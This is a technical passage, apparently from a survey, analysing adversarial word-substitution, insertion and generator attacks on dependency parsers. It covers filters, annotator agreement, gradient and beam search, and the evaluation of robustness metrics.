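A similar problem affects the comparison between this 44% and the 51% of the older attack by Zheng and colleagues, which took its candidates from BERT and applied only a POS filter. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the older attack's successes were invalid, and the examples they print support this. The POS filter allowed the older attack to replace "had" with "were", which produced "Most of those freed were spent at least 25 years in prison". It also allowed the attack to change "He used better than 5,000 words" to "He used better than 5,000 times", where the noun is no longer the object of "used".

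The seven-point gap is still a poor estimate of how many older successes were invalid, and not only because the counting rules differ. With three filters, the newer attack succeeded 71% of the time and produced sentences of about the same perplexity as the older one (255 and 268). More sources of candidates and a different search raised its success rate, and the last filter lowered it again. In the end, the two attacks also lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, 6.8 points of UAS for the older attack and 6.5 for the newer one.

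Fewer than 2% of BERT's candidates passed all four filters, compared with about 10% of those that Wang and colleagues found by searching for nearby word vectors. They take this as evidence that BERT's candidates are worse, but part of the difference arises because the embedding filter uses the same vectors that were used to find the other candidates.

### What human annotators found

Both groups asked people whether the edited sentences had kept their structure. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 sentences at random for each type of attack and showed the originals and edited versions to three postgraduates with at least three years of research experience in parsing. A majority judged the structure unchanged in 75% of the black-box examples and 80% of the white-box ones. Wang and colleagues also used 100 sentences, three postgraduates and a majority vote, and found that 85% of the sentences had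 kept their structure. In a separate test of fluency, their annotators preferred the newer attack's sentence to the older one's in 80 of 100 cases.

The 85% and 75% come from different annotators rating different sentences. Wang and colleagues took the older figure from the earlier paper and didn't have those sentences rated again for structure. With samples of 100, the 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The fluency result is much more reliable because the same people compared both attacks directly.

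In the check by Zheng and colleagues, specialists in parsing didn't always agree about whether an edit had changed a sentence's tree. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer on 82% to 93% of sentences, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. Two people who each answer "unchanged" 80% of the time at random would agree on 68% of sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.54 for the white-box examples and 0.67 for the black-box ones.

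The design may also bias annotators toward the original tree. An annotator who has just read "pizza with cutlery" may carry that structure over to the edited sentence, and can answer a yes-or-no question without checking each arc. A stronger test would have annotators draw the edited sentence's tree without seeing the original sentence.

Han and colleagues came closer to this. Their volunteers marked the wrong arcs in the victim parser's trees for 50 edited sentences, so the check didn't depend on the original tree. They found at least one error in 72% of the sentences, and 18.3% of all arcs were wrong. The volunteers could see the reference parsers' trees, which may have influenced them, and with 50 sentences the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

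### Why the two rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying an attack's success rate by its share of preserved trees gives its rate of valid errors only if edits that change the correct tree are no more likely to count as successes than edits that preserve it. They are probably more likely to, because a parser that gets the new tree right can be marked wrong for differing from the old one. The similar products for the older black-box attack (51% × 75% = 38%) and the newer one (44% × 85% = 37%) therefore don't show that the two attacks find valid errors equally often.

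Out of every 100 sentences, the older attack succeeds on 51 and changes the trees of 25. Given only these two published rates, the share of sentences where the attack succeeds and the tree stays intact could be anywhere from 26%, if all 25 changed trees belong to successes, to 51%, if none do. The same reasoning gives a range of 29% to 44% for the newer attack.

These ranges assume that the annotators saw a random sample of all attacked sentences at the 15% budget. If they saw only successful attacks, multiplying the two rates would give the share of sentences with a successful attack and an intact tree. Neither group reports which kind of sample it used. Even that share would miss some real parser errors, because a parser can make a mistake in one part of a sentence after an edit has changed the correct tree in another. Annotators could measure the rate of real errors directly by checking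 the particular arcs counted as errors in a sample of successful attacks.

### Treebanks with new words and old trees

Kasai and Frank applied the same assumption to a whole treebank. They replaced words in PTB sentences with random choices from the 50 most frequent words with the same tag, and kept the gold trees. The biaffine parser's UAS fell from 93.6% to 62.6% when they replaced every word, and to 84.1% when they replaced only content words. They acknowledge that any tree for some of these sentences may be arbitrary, so the fall in UAS alone doesn't measure how badly the parser did.

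Their experiment with blanked-out words gives a clearer answer. A blank can't suggest a new structure, but it does remove information, which would lower any parser's score. To measure that effect, Kasai and Frank trained a second parser using only tags and function words, and it reached 90.7%. The ordinary parser reached only 84.9% when they blanked out the content words, although it had the same information. About 3 of the 8.7 points it lost therefore reflect the missing information. The other 6 or so come from its dependence on particular words, not from changes in the correct tree.

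Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, tried to keep the original trees valid by choosing replacements more carefully. Their program, SPUD, replaces nouns, proper names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in UD treebanks for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. Each new word must appear elsewhere in the treebank with the same tag, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. SPUD then finds the right inflected form and applies rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" before a consonant. Native speakers with linguistic training reviewed samples of at least 100 sentence pairs over two or three rounds, and the team revised the rules in response.

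Annotators rated 78% of the English SPUD sentences as grammatical, against 36% for an older method that matches only tags and morphological features. The rates were 73% and 10% in German, and 87% and 0% in French. The samples were small, with 39 English, 153 German and 30 French sentences. Both methods also change far more words than a small-budget attack does. If ten words changed in each English sentence and each replacement succeeded or failed independently, the English rates would imply that about 98% of SPUD's individual replacements were fine, against about 90% of the older method's.

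SPUD's rule should block "it stays the shuttle", because it requires "stay" to appear with an object somewhere in the treebank. It may still allow "pineapple" to replace "cutlery", because the treebank could easily contain a sentence such as "She covered it with pineapple", where the word has the required relations. The old tree is then a possible analysis of the new sentence, but not the one most readers would choose. A possible analysis may be enough for a treebank of deliberate nonsense, but it isn't enough for an attack, where the parser is counted as wrong if it chooses the analysis most readers would.

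### The case against strict filters

Filters that discard doubtful edits also discard good ones. SPUD sentences are improbable by design, and in every language that Arps and colleagues tested, at least three-quarters of them had a higher perplexity than the original. Yet annotators judged most of the English, French and German sentences they rated to be grammatical, so a perplexity filter would probably reject many sentences whose trees are intact. The embedding filter also rejects good edits if it excludes replacing "white" with "black", which almost no one would say changes the syntax.

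Parsers also have to handle unexpected words outside experiments. Old parliamentary debates and technical reports contain many word combinations to which GPT-2 would assign low probability. If a parser fails on them, the failure is real even though the perplexity filter would have excluded similar sentences from the test. A low attack success rate under strict filters therefore shows that a parser can handle likely, near-synonymous replacements, but does not show how well it handles correct and surprising ones.

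The argument for filters is that a parser error proves little if the sentence also confuses people, and the older attack did produce such sentences. Annotators could estimate how many valid successes each filter removes by checking 100 successful attacks from each row of the filter table. With only the POS filter, the attack's success rate was 45 points higher than with all the filters. If half of those extra successes were valid, the attack with all the filters would miss a parser error in more than one sentence in five.

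## How word substitutions are chosen

Even after strict filtering, a sentence can have thousands of permitted edits, so an attack needs a quick way to find the harmful ones. Attacks usually choose which word to change first, and then choose its replacement. The attacks by Zheng et al. and Wang et al. both follow this order but make the two choices differently.

### The black-box attack

The black-box attack of Zheng and colleagues first tests how much the parser depends on each word. It replaces one word at a time with the parser's symbol for unknown words, parses the sentence, and calculates UAS against the gold tree. It then keeps the κ positions where the replacement lowers UAS most; κ is the edit budget in words.

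At each weak spot, the language model BERT generates up to 50 candidate words that fit the context. The attack discards those whose POS tag differs from the original word's, tries each of the others in the sentence, and keeps the one that lowers UAS most. Zheng and colleagues also tried taking candidates from a word's nearest neighbours among word vectors. These often didn't fit the sentence, because a word has the same neighbours in every context.

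One published example is "The centers normally are closed through the weekend." The attack is not allowed to replace articles, punctuation or, in the main experiments, prepositions. That leaves "centers", "normally", "are", "closed" and "weekend", so the first step takes five parser runs. The finished attack replaces "normally" with "usually", and the biaffine parser makes a new mistake.

The attacker sees only the parser's trees, but calculating UAS also requires the gold tree. Someone attacking a parser on new text wouldn't have a gold tree, but could use the parser's tree for the unedited sentence instead. If the parser gets more than 95% of heads right, the ranking would usually be much the same.

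UAS is a coarse measure of how vulnerable each position is. In a sentence with ten scored words, it changes in steps of ten points, so many positions will tie, and the published pseudo-code has no rule for breaking ties. UAS also includes the arcs that touch the changed word, which the success rule excludes. The attack may therefore choose a replacement that causes two errors in those arcs over one that causes a single error elsewhere, and fail as a result.

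The pseudo-code also tests every candidate in the original sentence, even after the attack has chosen replacements for other words. If the program followed it literally, it would return a sentence containing only the last replacement. But the attack changed 2.23 words on average at the largest budget, so the program must combine the replacements somehow. Anyone repeating the experiment should check how in the code, which is public in zjiehang's GitHub repository *DPAttack*.

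### What the 2021 attack changed

Wang and colleagues kept the unknown-word test but gave UAS and LAS equal weight when measuring the damage:

I(x, xᵢ) = 0.5 ΔUAS + 0.5 ΔLAS,

where each Δ is the fall in that score when the unknown-word symbol replaces word i. In a ten-word sentence, a wrong head adds 10 points to I and a wrong label on a correct head adds 5. The attack can therefore detect edits that disturb only the labels, and fewer positions should tie.

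They also took candidates from four sources: BERT, the word vectors from their embedding filter, the dictionary WordNet, and a method from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019). This method relies on HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same units as a sense of the other.

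On average, roughly three candidates per word passed the filters. About two came from the word vectors, 0.54 from BERT, and 0.6 from HowNet and WordNet together. BERT could supply only words that it stores as a single token, which excludes many rarer words. The other sources let the attack use substitutes such as "emancipated" for "freed" and "eyewitnesses" for "witnesses".

Wang and colleagues also changed the search, testing each candidate on the sentence as already edited. After replacing "freed" with "emancipated", for example, the attack keeps "emancipated" in the sentence while it tests candidates for another word, and measures any further fall in accuracy. If no candidate lowers accuracy further, it leaves that word unchanged. Each new edit therefore makes the parse worse, whereas the older attack chose replacements separately, so two of them could cancel each other out.

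The newer attack can also try more positions. With a budget of three edits, the older attack tries only its top three positions, even if none of them has a harmful candidate. The newer one works down the ranked list, skipping words with no harmful candidate, until it has made three replacements or run out of words.

The new search probably explains part of the gap between the two attacks when both used only a POS filter (89% against 51%), but the newer attack also had more candidates and a different success rule. Wang and colleagues didn't run their search on BERT's candidates alone, which would have helped separate these effects. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) criticise the same practice in attacks on text classifiers. When researchers introduce a new search and a new set of permitted edits together, readers can't tell which raised the success rate.

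### Using the parser's gradients

The black-box attack learns nothing from an edit that almost causes an error, because the tree stays the same. A white-box attack can use the parser's arc scores, which show how close each arc is to changing. Zheng and colleagues add up these margins over the whole sentence:

F(x) = Σₘ max[s(h, m) − max s(j, m), −δ], where the inner maximum is over all heads j other than h.

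Here h is the correct head of word m, so the difference is the margin between the correct arc and its best rival. The attack tries to reduce F, which is large when the correct arcs are well ahead. The constant δ limits how much one error can lower F. Once a rival is ahead by more than δ, increasing its lead doesn't reduce F further, so the attack concentrates on other arcs.

Every word enters the parser as a vector of numbers, its embedding e. The gradient of F with respect to eᵢ gives the direction in which moving that embedding would raise F fastest, and its length gives the rate. The attack uses the length as the word's importance:

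S(xᵢ) = ‖∂F/∂eᵢ‖.

One calculation gives the importance of every word, whereas the unknown-word test needs a separate parser run for each.

The attacker can't move an embedding freely, because the result has to be the embedding of a real word. The attack therefore calculates where it would like the embedding to be, at a distance α from the original in the direction that lowers F, and picks the candidate closest to that point:

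x*ᵢ = argmin over candidates w of ‖e_w − (eᵢ − (α / S(xᵢ)) ∂F/∂eᵢ)‖.

The candidates again come from BERT and a POS filter. If d is the difference between a candidate's embedding and the original word's, and g is the gradient divided by its length, the squared distance in this formula equals

‖d‖² + 2α g·d + α².

The last term is the same for every candidate. The first favours words close to the original, and the second favours words that the gradient predicts will lower F. A larger α gives more weight to the predicted drop in F. In the experiments, α was 15, and the attack ran for up to 40 trials per sentence, stopping early if UAS fell by more than 30%.

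The prediction is reliable only for small changes to an embedding, and replacing a word often changes it a lot. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate of which candidate will do the most damage. The black-box attack instead tests every candidate to identify the most damaging one.

### A three-word example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In the command "Demand early payment", the correct tree attaches "Demand" to the root, "payment" to "Demand" and "early" to "payment". The attack will replace "early" with "full", which should not change the correct tree. For each word, the table gives the score of the correct head, then the score of the highest-scoring incorrect head.

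| Word | Correct head | Best rival | Scores before | Margin before | Scores after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | root | payment | 7 and 5 | 2 | 5 and 6 | −1 |
| early / full | payment | Demand | 9 and 4 | 5 | 9 and 4.5 | 4.5 |
| payment | Demand | root | 8 and 6 | 2 | 7 and 6.5 | 0.5 |

Before the edit, F = 2 + 5 + 2 = 9. If the gradients have lengths 0.5 for "Demand", 1 for "early" and 0.8 for "payment", the attack chooses "early".

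This example uses embeddings with two numbers instead of the 100 in the real parser. The embedding of "early" is (4, 5), its gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and α is 5. The target point is (4, 5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1).

| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change in F | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | (4, 4) | −0.8 | 4.2 |
| full | (2, 2) | −3.6 | 1.4 |
| direct | (−3, 0) | −8.2 | 4.1 |

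The attack picks "full" because it is closest to the target, even though "direct" has the largest predicted effect. With α = 15, the target would be (−5, −7), and the attack would pick "direct".

After the edit, F is 4, a little lower than the predicted 5.4. The correct tree scores 5 + 9 + 7 = 21, but the tree with "payment" at the top and the other two words attached to it scores 6 + 9 + 6.5 = 21.5, so the parser returns that one. In effect, it treats "Demand" as a noun modifying "payment". The attack counts as a success because UAS falls from 100% to 33% and neither of the two lost arcs involved the changed word.

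After the edit, "payment" has the wrong head even though its margin is still positive. "Payment" and "Demand" can't depend on each other, so the parser has to drop one of the two arcs. F treats each word separately and ignores this constraint, so it is an imperfect predictor of the tree the parser will return.

### Success at three budgets

Zheng and colleagues ran both attacks on the PTB test set. The results below are for the word-only version of the biaffine parser, which had a UAS of 95.52 before any edits.

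| Budget | Black-box success | UAS after | Words changed | White-box success | UAS after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 90.91 | 0.99 | 55% | 87.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 49% | 89.38 | 1.52 | 68% | 83.73 | 1.50 |
| 15% | 51% | 88.69 | 2.23 | 77% | 80.35 | 2.40 |

At the largest budget, the white-box attack lowers UAS by 15.17 points, or about three more wrong heads in every 20 words, and the black-box attack lowers it by 6.83 points. On average, the two attacks change a similar number of words at the 10% and 15% budgets. The averages at 5% are hard to compare because failed attempts seem to be counted differently for each attack.

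Tripling the budget adds 22 points to the white-box success rate but only 9 to the black-box rate, probably because the black-box attack ranks word positions only once, before it changes anything. The white-box attack selects each word inside its main loop, so its choices can reflect earlier replacements, and it has up to 40 trials.

The gap between the two attacks also shows how often the black-box search misses a successful edit. Both attacks use BERT's candidates, the same POS filter and the same budgets. If they also round the budget the same way, the black-box attack missed an available successful edit in at least 26 of every 100 sentences at the 15% budget, and in at least 13 of every 100 at the 5% budget. At 5%, it changes about one word per sentence and tries every candidate at the position it has selected, so many of those misses must come from selecting the wrong position or from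 choosing a candidate whose errors don't count under the success rule.

### Reaching a separate phrase

The same gradients can show which part of a sentence most influences another. Zheng and colleagues use them to choose the phrases in their phrase-level attack, which edits a source phrase to cause an error in a target phrase. Both phrases are 4 to 12 words long. They calculate F over the target phrase alone, then add up the lengths of its gradients for the words in the source phrase. They rank the pair with the highest total first.

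The attack can replace words with any others in the vocabulary, so the edited phrase can become nonsense. It therefore tests whether editing one phrase causes parsing errors in another, not whether a parser fails on fluent sentences. When at least one word separated the two phrases, the white-box attack succeeded on 28.66% of the 1,340 suitable sentences and the black-box attack on 21.72%. The black-box attack tries phrase pairs and random words until a combination works, and it took more than twice as long as the white-box attack to find the most vulnerable pairs.

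In the white-box version, Zheng and colleagues replace three words at once to avoid getting stuck where no single replacement helps. Their sentence-level attacks still have this problem.

### Edits that work only together

In the toy example, the correct tree of the unedited sentence scores 24 and its closest rival scores 20. Suppose that replacing either "early" or "payment" narrows this gap by 2.5 points, and that the effects add. Either edit alone leaves the correct tree 1.5 points ahead, so the parser still chooses it. Making both edits puts the rival 1 point ahead.

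A greedy search chooses the best edit available at each step and never revisits earlier choices. If it scores edits only by UAS, it can't distinguish these two edits from harmless ones, since each alone leaves UAS at 100%. Wang and colleagues' search would discard both, because it requires every replacement to lower accuracy immediately. The older black-box attack might find the pair by luck, as it seems to make replacements even when they do no damage.

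Margins help here, because F falls after the first edit even though the tree doesn't change. But the edit that lowers F most may still use up budget without causing an error, while two edits that looked less promising would have caused one.

Experiments on text classifiers suggest that such cases are common. Yang and colleagues exhaustively tested edits to short film reviews and found that BERT withstood every edit on 80% of the reviews with one replacement, but on only 60% with two. On one review in five, the attacker therefore needed two edits together. For those reviews, a search that used only the classifier's final answer would have had no information to guide its first edit.

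A greedy search's success rate is only a lower bound on what the permitted edits can achieve, partly because the search can miss pairs of edits that work together. The rate isn't a lower bound on genuine parser errors, because some of the edits counted as successes may have changed the sentence's correct tree.

### The cost of searching further

The 20-word sentence used earlier to count edits had 12 replaceable words, 50 candidates for each, and a budget of three edits. The table shows the most parser runs each search would need for this sentence.

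| Search | Calculation | Parser runs |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack of 2020 | 12 + 3 × 50 | 162 |
| Search of 2021, with the same candidates | 12 + 12 × 50 | 612 |
| Greedy search that retests every position after each edit | 600 + 550 + 500 | 1,650 |
| Beam search that keeps eight sentences | 600 + 8 × 550 + 8 × 500 | 9,000 |
| Every edit of one or two words | 600 + 165,000 | 165,600 |
| Every edit of up to three words | 600 + 165,000 + 27,500,000 | 27,665,600 |

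At 1,000 sentences a second, exhaustive search over three edits would take about two years for a test set of 2,416 such sentences. Checking every edit of one or two words would take less than five days, which is feasible for a research group, and would show how many sentences have a harmful pair but no harmful single edit. The 2020 and 2021 attacks didn't include this check.

Shorter candidate lists make exhaustive search practical for larger budgets. Yang and colleagues allowed at most five candidates per word on reviews averaging 20 words. Against BERT, checking all two-word edits took two or three seconds per review on average, and checking all three-word edits took less than half a minute. On much longer reviews, proving that no edit of up to three words worked took nearly two hours per review.

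### Beam search

Beam search lies between greedy and exhaustive search. In the first round it tries every one-word replacement in the sentence and keeps the b most promising results, where b is the beam width. In the second round it tries every further replacement in each of those b sentences and again keeps the best b. It continues until an edit succeeds or the budget runs out. Greedy search is the special case b = 1. With b = 8, the search keeps an edit that ranks fifth in the first round, so it can still find a pair of edits that includes it.

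Yoo and colleagues compared search methods on text classifiers while keeping the permitted edits the same. The table shows their results for BERT on short film reviews, with candidate substitutes from HowNet or WordNet. Query counts are averages over successfully attacked reviews.

| Search | Success, HowNet | Queries, HowNet | Success, WordNet | Queries, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, ranked by the unknown-word test | 53.6% | 58 | 55.6% | 40 |
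| Greedy, retesting every position | 78.6% | 214 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 81.2% | 632 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

With HowNet, most of the gain comes from retesting every position after each edit, and a wider beam adds only 2.6 points. With WordNet, the wider beam adds more than retesting does. The attacks on parsers by Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both rank positions once, as in the first row, so either change might raise their success rates.

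These attacks on classifiers had no small edit budget and could change any word outside a fixed list of common ones, so the number of words they needed is just as relevant. On longer reviews, with candidates from word vectors, successful attacks changed an average of 6.48% of the words with the one-pass search and 3.20% with beam search. To avoid distortion from some methods succeeding on harder texts, Yoo and colleagues calculated these averages only on reviews that every method had attacked successfully. Under a 5% budget, a difference of that size could determine whether an attack succeeds.

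Particle swarm search, which Zang and colleagues adapted to word substitution, maintains a population of edited sentences. In each round, the search may copy words into each sentence from that sentence's best version so far and from the best version found overall, and it may also change a word at random. Yoo and colleagues found that particle swarm search needed about six times as many queries as beam search with b = 8, for a success rate only 1.2% higher on average. They recommend beam search for inputs of one or two sentences, the length that parsers handle.

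Like beam search, Yang and colleagues' method keeps a fixed number of partly edited texts, but it samples some of them to test the remaining positions before choosing which word to change next. When all attacks used the same candidate words and could change up to a quarter of the text, this method fooled BERT on 65% of short reviews, compared with 61% for particle swarm and 34% for a greedy attack.

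Beam search is still used against classifiers, and *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a success rate of 97.16%. But classifiers usually return a confidence score, which shows whether an edit has brought the model closer to a mistake. If a parser returns only a tree, most first edits will tie, and the eight places in the beam will go to more or less arbitrary sentences. Beam search would be more useful with the margins from the white-box attack, or with a parser that also returns probabilities for its arcs.

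### Parser attacks since 2021

*SHARP* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents a black-box attack that scores each edited sentence for fluency, preserved meaning and damage to the output. It compares beam search on dependency parsing with Metropolis–Hastings sampling and a hybrid of the two. Metropolis–Hastings sampling proposes random changes and sometimes accepts one that lowers the score. It can therefore keep a first edit that does no damage alone but is harmful when combined with a second, though many of its proposals are wasted.

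Zhang and colleagues report a stronger attack than earlier methods on both POS tagging and dependency parsing. They require substitutions to preserve meaning. This requirement, like Wang and colleagues' embedding filter, is stricter than necessary for testing syntax, but it may help keep the correct parse tree unchanged.

No attack that searches for harmful word substitutions against a syntactic parser appears to have come out between 2024 and October 2026. The closest work is by Chen and colleagues, who altered German text in 2024 to imitate historical spellings and the errors that scanning software makes. They call these test sets adversarial, but they didn't search for the edits that harm a particular parser most. A parser that handles this kind of noise well could still fail on a word chosen to mislead it.

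## Insertions, deletions and rewritten sentences

Replacing a word keeps the number of arcs in the tree the same, but inserting or deleting a word changes it. To count wrong arcs after an insertion or deletion, an evaluator must first match the words in the original and edited sentences, and add a node to the gold tree or remove one.

### Matching words before comparing arcs

Treebank files usually store a tree as a list of head positions. For "Casey hugged Kim" the list is 2, 0, 2, where 0 stands for the root. Inserting "warmly" before the verb moves "hugged" to position 3, and the correct list becomes 3, 3, 0, 3.

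| Word | Position before | Head before | Position after | Head after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | 1 | 2 (hugged) | 1 | 3 (hugged) |
| warmly | – | – | 2 | 3 (hugged) |
| hugged | 2 | 0 (root) | 3 | 0 (root) |
| Kim | 3 | 2 (hugged) | 4 | 3 (hugged) |

Comparing the two lists position by position would give no matches, although the second tree is correct. Aligning the words first shows that all three original words have kept their heads.

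An attack that makes its own edits can record the alignment as it goes. If a model rewrites the whole sentence, researchers must reconstruct the alignment, usually from the smallest set of edits that turns one sentence into the other. That set may not be unique. If "from Toronto" becomes "from from Toronto", either "from" could be the new word.

### Which edits leave the other arcs alone

An inserted word that has no dependents adds one arc to the correct tree and can leave the others unchanged. Adverbs such as "warmly" are the standard example. Sometimes the adverb's head is ambiguous. Inserting "often" into "People who exercise live longer" gives "People who exercise often live longer", where "often" could modify either verb. The original five words keep their heads in both readings, so an evaluation can avoid the ambiguity by ignoring the new word's arc.

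Deleting an adjective is similarly safe if no other word depends on it. When "She wore a white dress" becomes "She wore a dress", the tree loses the arc from "dress" to "white" and keeps the other four. In "a very white dress", the same deletion would leave "very" without a head. Other words can be unsafe to delete even if they have no dependents. For example, deleting "Casey" from "Casey hugged Kim" removes the subject.

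Deleting a preposition shows what can go wrong. The table uses the PTB convention, in which a preposition is the head of its noun.

| Word | Head in "Casey ate pizza with cutlery" | Head in "Casey ate pizza cutlery" |
|---|---|---|
| Casey | ate | ate |
| ate | root | root |
| pizza | ate | cutlery |
| with | ate | – |
| cutlery | with | ate |

Deleting "with" leaves "cutlery" without a head. A simple repair is to attach it to "ate", the head of "with", which always produces a valid tree. But most readers would take "pizza cutlery" as a compound noun, so "pizza" needs a new head too, even though it had no arc to "with". A parser that got this right would lose a point for "pizza" if researchers scored it against the old tree. The problem is harder to spot in UD, where "with" has no dependents, so a test that looked only for dependents would allow its deletion.

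Deleting a verb usually does more damage. Deleting "hugged" from "Casey hugged Kim" leaves both remaining words without a head and the root without its only dependent, and the resulting "Casey Kim" reads like a person's name.

An attacker can avoid stranding words by deleting a word together with everything that depends on it, such as the whole phrase "with cutlery". *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for testing language-processing systems, includes edits of this kind. It can insert adverbs before verbs and add or remove adjuncts, which are modifiers the rest of the sentence doesn't need. In one example, "He loves NLP" becomes "He, who was born in China, loves NLP", which adds five words and two commas to a three-word sentence. A 15% budget on a 20-word sentence allows three edits, enough to delete a short prepositional phrase but not to insert that clause.

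Gui and colleagues also count negation as safe for dependency parsing, as in the change from "John lives in Ireland" to "John doesn't live in Ireland". Under UD, the original arcs do stay the same, since "does" and "n't" both attach to "live". In a scheme that makes the auxiliary the head of the clause, however, "does" becomes the root and "live" depends on it. The edit also takes three operations in PTB tokens (two insertions and a replacement).

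In the toolkit's evaluation, three people rated 100 pairs of original and edited texts for each type of edit and task. In texts for POS tagging, inserted adverbs lowered the average grammaticality score from 3.68 to 3.59 out of 5. The raters judged plausibility and grammaticality, but not whether the edits preserved syntactic structure. The toolkit makes these edits without using the model under test, so they show the effect of a typical insertion rather than the worst one.

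### Missing and extra words in real text

Language learners and translation programs also omit words and add extra ones, even when no attacker is involved. Hashemi and Hwa (2016), in *An Evaluation of Parser Robustness for Ungrammatical Sentences*, tested eight dependency parsers on 10,000 sentences by learners of English and 10,000 machine translations from French. Every sentence contained at least one error and came with a human correction. About half of the learner sentences had exactly one error, while more than a quarter of the translations needed ten or more word edits.

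They had no gold trees for these sentences, so they compared each parser's tree for the faulty sentence with the same parser's tree for the corrected one. This measures how far an error changes the parse, not whether either parse is correct. They took the word alignment from the annotations in the learner corpus and, for the translations, from a tool that measures translation errors.

Their score leaves out arcs that touch an extra or missing word. If S is the number of arcs that the two trees share, then

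precision = S / (arcs in the faulty sentence that touch no extra word),

recall = S / (arcs in the corrected sentence that touch no missing word),

and the final score, robustness F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. In their example, a learner writes "I appreciate all about this" instead of "I appreciate all this". Three of the five arcs in the faulty sentence touch "about", and the other two match the corrected sentence, so precision is 2/2. Recall is 2/4, because "all" and "this" no longer have their original heads. The F1 score is two-thirds. The parser loses nothing for attaching the extra word somewhere, but it does lose points when that word takes over other words' arcs.

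Parsers trained on the PTB scored between 92.8% and 93.7% on the learner sentences and between 73.2% and 77.8% on the translations. Hashemi and Hwa then looked at sentences with a single error. All the parsers did best when a word needed replacing, and missing words caused the most trouble.

This suggests that an attacker might do more harm by deleting a word than by replacing one, but part of the difference may come from how the score is calculated. Suppose the corrected sentence has ten words and the learner left out a preposition with one dependent, a noun. Two of the ten arcs in the corrected tree touch the preposition, so recall is calculated over the other eight. The faulty sentence has nine arcs, and all nine count towards precision because it has no extra word. But the noun's arc counts as wrong because its original head is missing. Even a parser that leaves every other arc unchanged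 gets a precision of 8/9, a recall of 8/8 and an F1 score of 94%. A parser can still score 100% if the learner adds a word, or leaves out a word with no dependents, such as an article. The score would be fairer if it also left out the arc of any word whose original head is missing.

Hashemi and Hwa also compared learner sentences in which at most one word separated each of three errors from the next with sentences in which at least six words did. Every parser trained on the PTB did worse when the errors were close. An attacker with three edits might therefore do better by placing them close together, but the attack by Zheng and colleagues tests each position separately. Later attacks targeted the biaffine and stack-pointer parsers, which were not among the eight tested here and may have different weaknesses.

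### A generator that rewrites the sentence

Han and colleagues trained a model to write adversarial sentences instead of searching for individual edits. Their generator is a sequence-to-sequence model, which reads one sentence and writes another word by word, so it can insert, delete, replace and reorder words freely. They first trained it to reproduce PTB sentences from a deliberately corrupted internal representation, then used reinforcement learning to train it to change them. Each new version of a sentence receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded wordings more likely.

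The reward depends only on the parsers' trees and two measures of sentence quality, so the attack is black-box. Training took three passes through the data, each lasting about six hours. The trained generator produces an adversarial sentence without running the victim parser, whereas the search by Zheng and colleagues can take more than a hundred parser runs for one sentence.

For an original sentence x and a generated sentence x̂, the reward is

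s(x, x̂) = α sₚ(x̂) + β s_f(x̂) + γ sₘ(x, x̂).

The first term compares the tree A from the victim parser with the trees B and C from the two reference parsers:

sₚ(x̂) = −f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C).

The victim was the biaffine parser, and the references were the stack-pointer parser and BiST (Kiperwasser and Goldberg, 2016). Han and colleagues say f measures the difference between two trees, but the signs in sₚ make sense only if f measures agreement. Suppose f is the share of words with the same head in both trees. If the victim agrees with one reference on 60% of words and with the other on 70%, and the references agree with each other on 90%, then sₚ = −0.6 − 0.7 + 0.9 = −0.4. If the references agreed on only 70%, sₚ would be −0.6. Three identical trees give −1, and the maximum is 1. The generator's reward is therefore highest when the references agree with each other and the victim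 differs from both.

The fluency term s_f is the negative of the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2. The meaning term sₘ is BERTScore, which uses word vectors from a language model to estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The weights were α = 1, β = 0.001 and γ = 100, so a rise of 100 in perplexity lowers the total score by 0.1, and a fall of 0.01 in BERTScore lowers it by 1. If f is a share of words, a loss of 1 equals half of the full range of sₚ.

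The meaning term thus discourages large changes, but it sets no hard cap on the number of edited words. When Han and colleagues used the same method against a POS tagger, it changed "Stocks kept falling." to "But stocks went falling.", with one insertion and one replacement. Even with the full stop counted as a word, that is two edits to a four-word sentence, or 50%, while the substitution attacks allowed at most 15%. The generator's success rate therefore can't be compared directly with those of the substitution attacks.

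### Results against the biaffine parser

Han and colleagues used a white-box substitution attack as a baseline. Like the attack by Zheng and colleagues, it follows the parser's gradients, but it takes only one step because the attacker can't calculate another gradient when the gold tree of the new sentence is unknown.

The table gives the share of words with a wrong head and the share of sentences with at least one such word. The first figure in each pair treats the references' trees as correct, and the second comes from human annotators.

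| PTB sentences | Perplexity | Wrong words: references / annotators | Wrong sentences: references / annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 156 | 4.6% / – | 40.7% / – |
| One-step substitution | 217 | 11.5% / 10.8% | 67.4% / 64% |
| Generator | 174 | 24.1% / 18.3% | 89.0% / 72% |

The generator beats the baseline by almost 22 points when wrong sentences are identified using the references, but by only 8 points when people identify them. If the annotators checked 50 of the baseline's sentences, as they did of the generator's, the 8-point gap is a difference of four sentences, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The gap in wrong words is stronger evidence that the generator does more damage, because it is based on many more individual judgements. The annotators also rated the generator's sentences as more fluent than the baseline's (3.84 against 3.21 out of 5), but less fluent than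 the original PTB sentences (4.64).

The generator's advantage over the baseline was smaller when Han and colleagues attacked the stack-pointer parser instead, using the biaffine parser as a reference. The generator succeeded on 80.1% of sentences and the baseline on 74.9%.

### When the reference parsers are wrong

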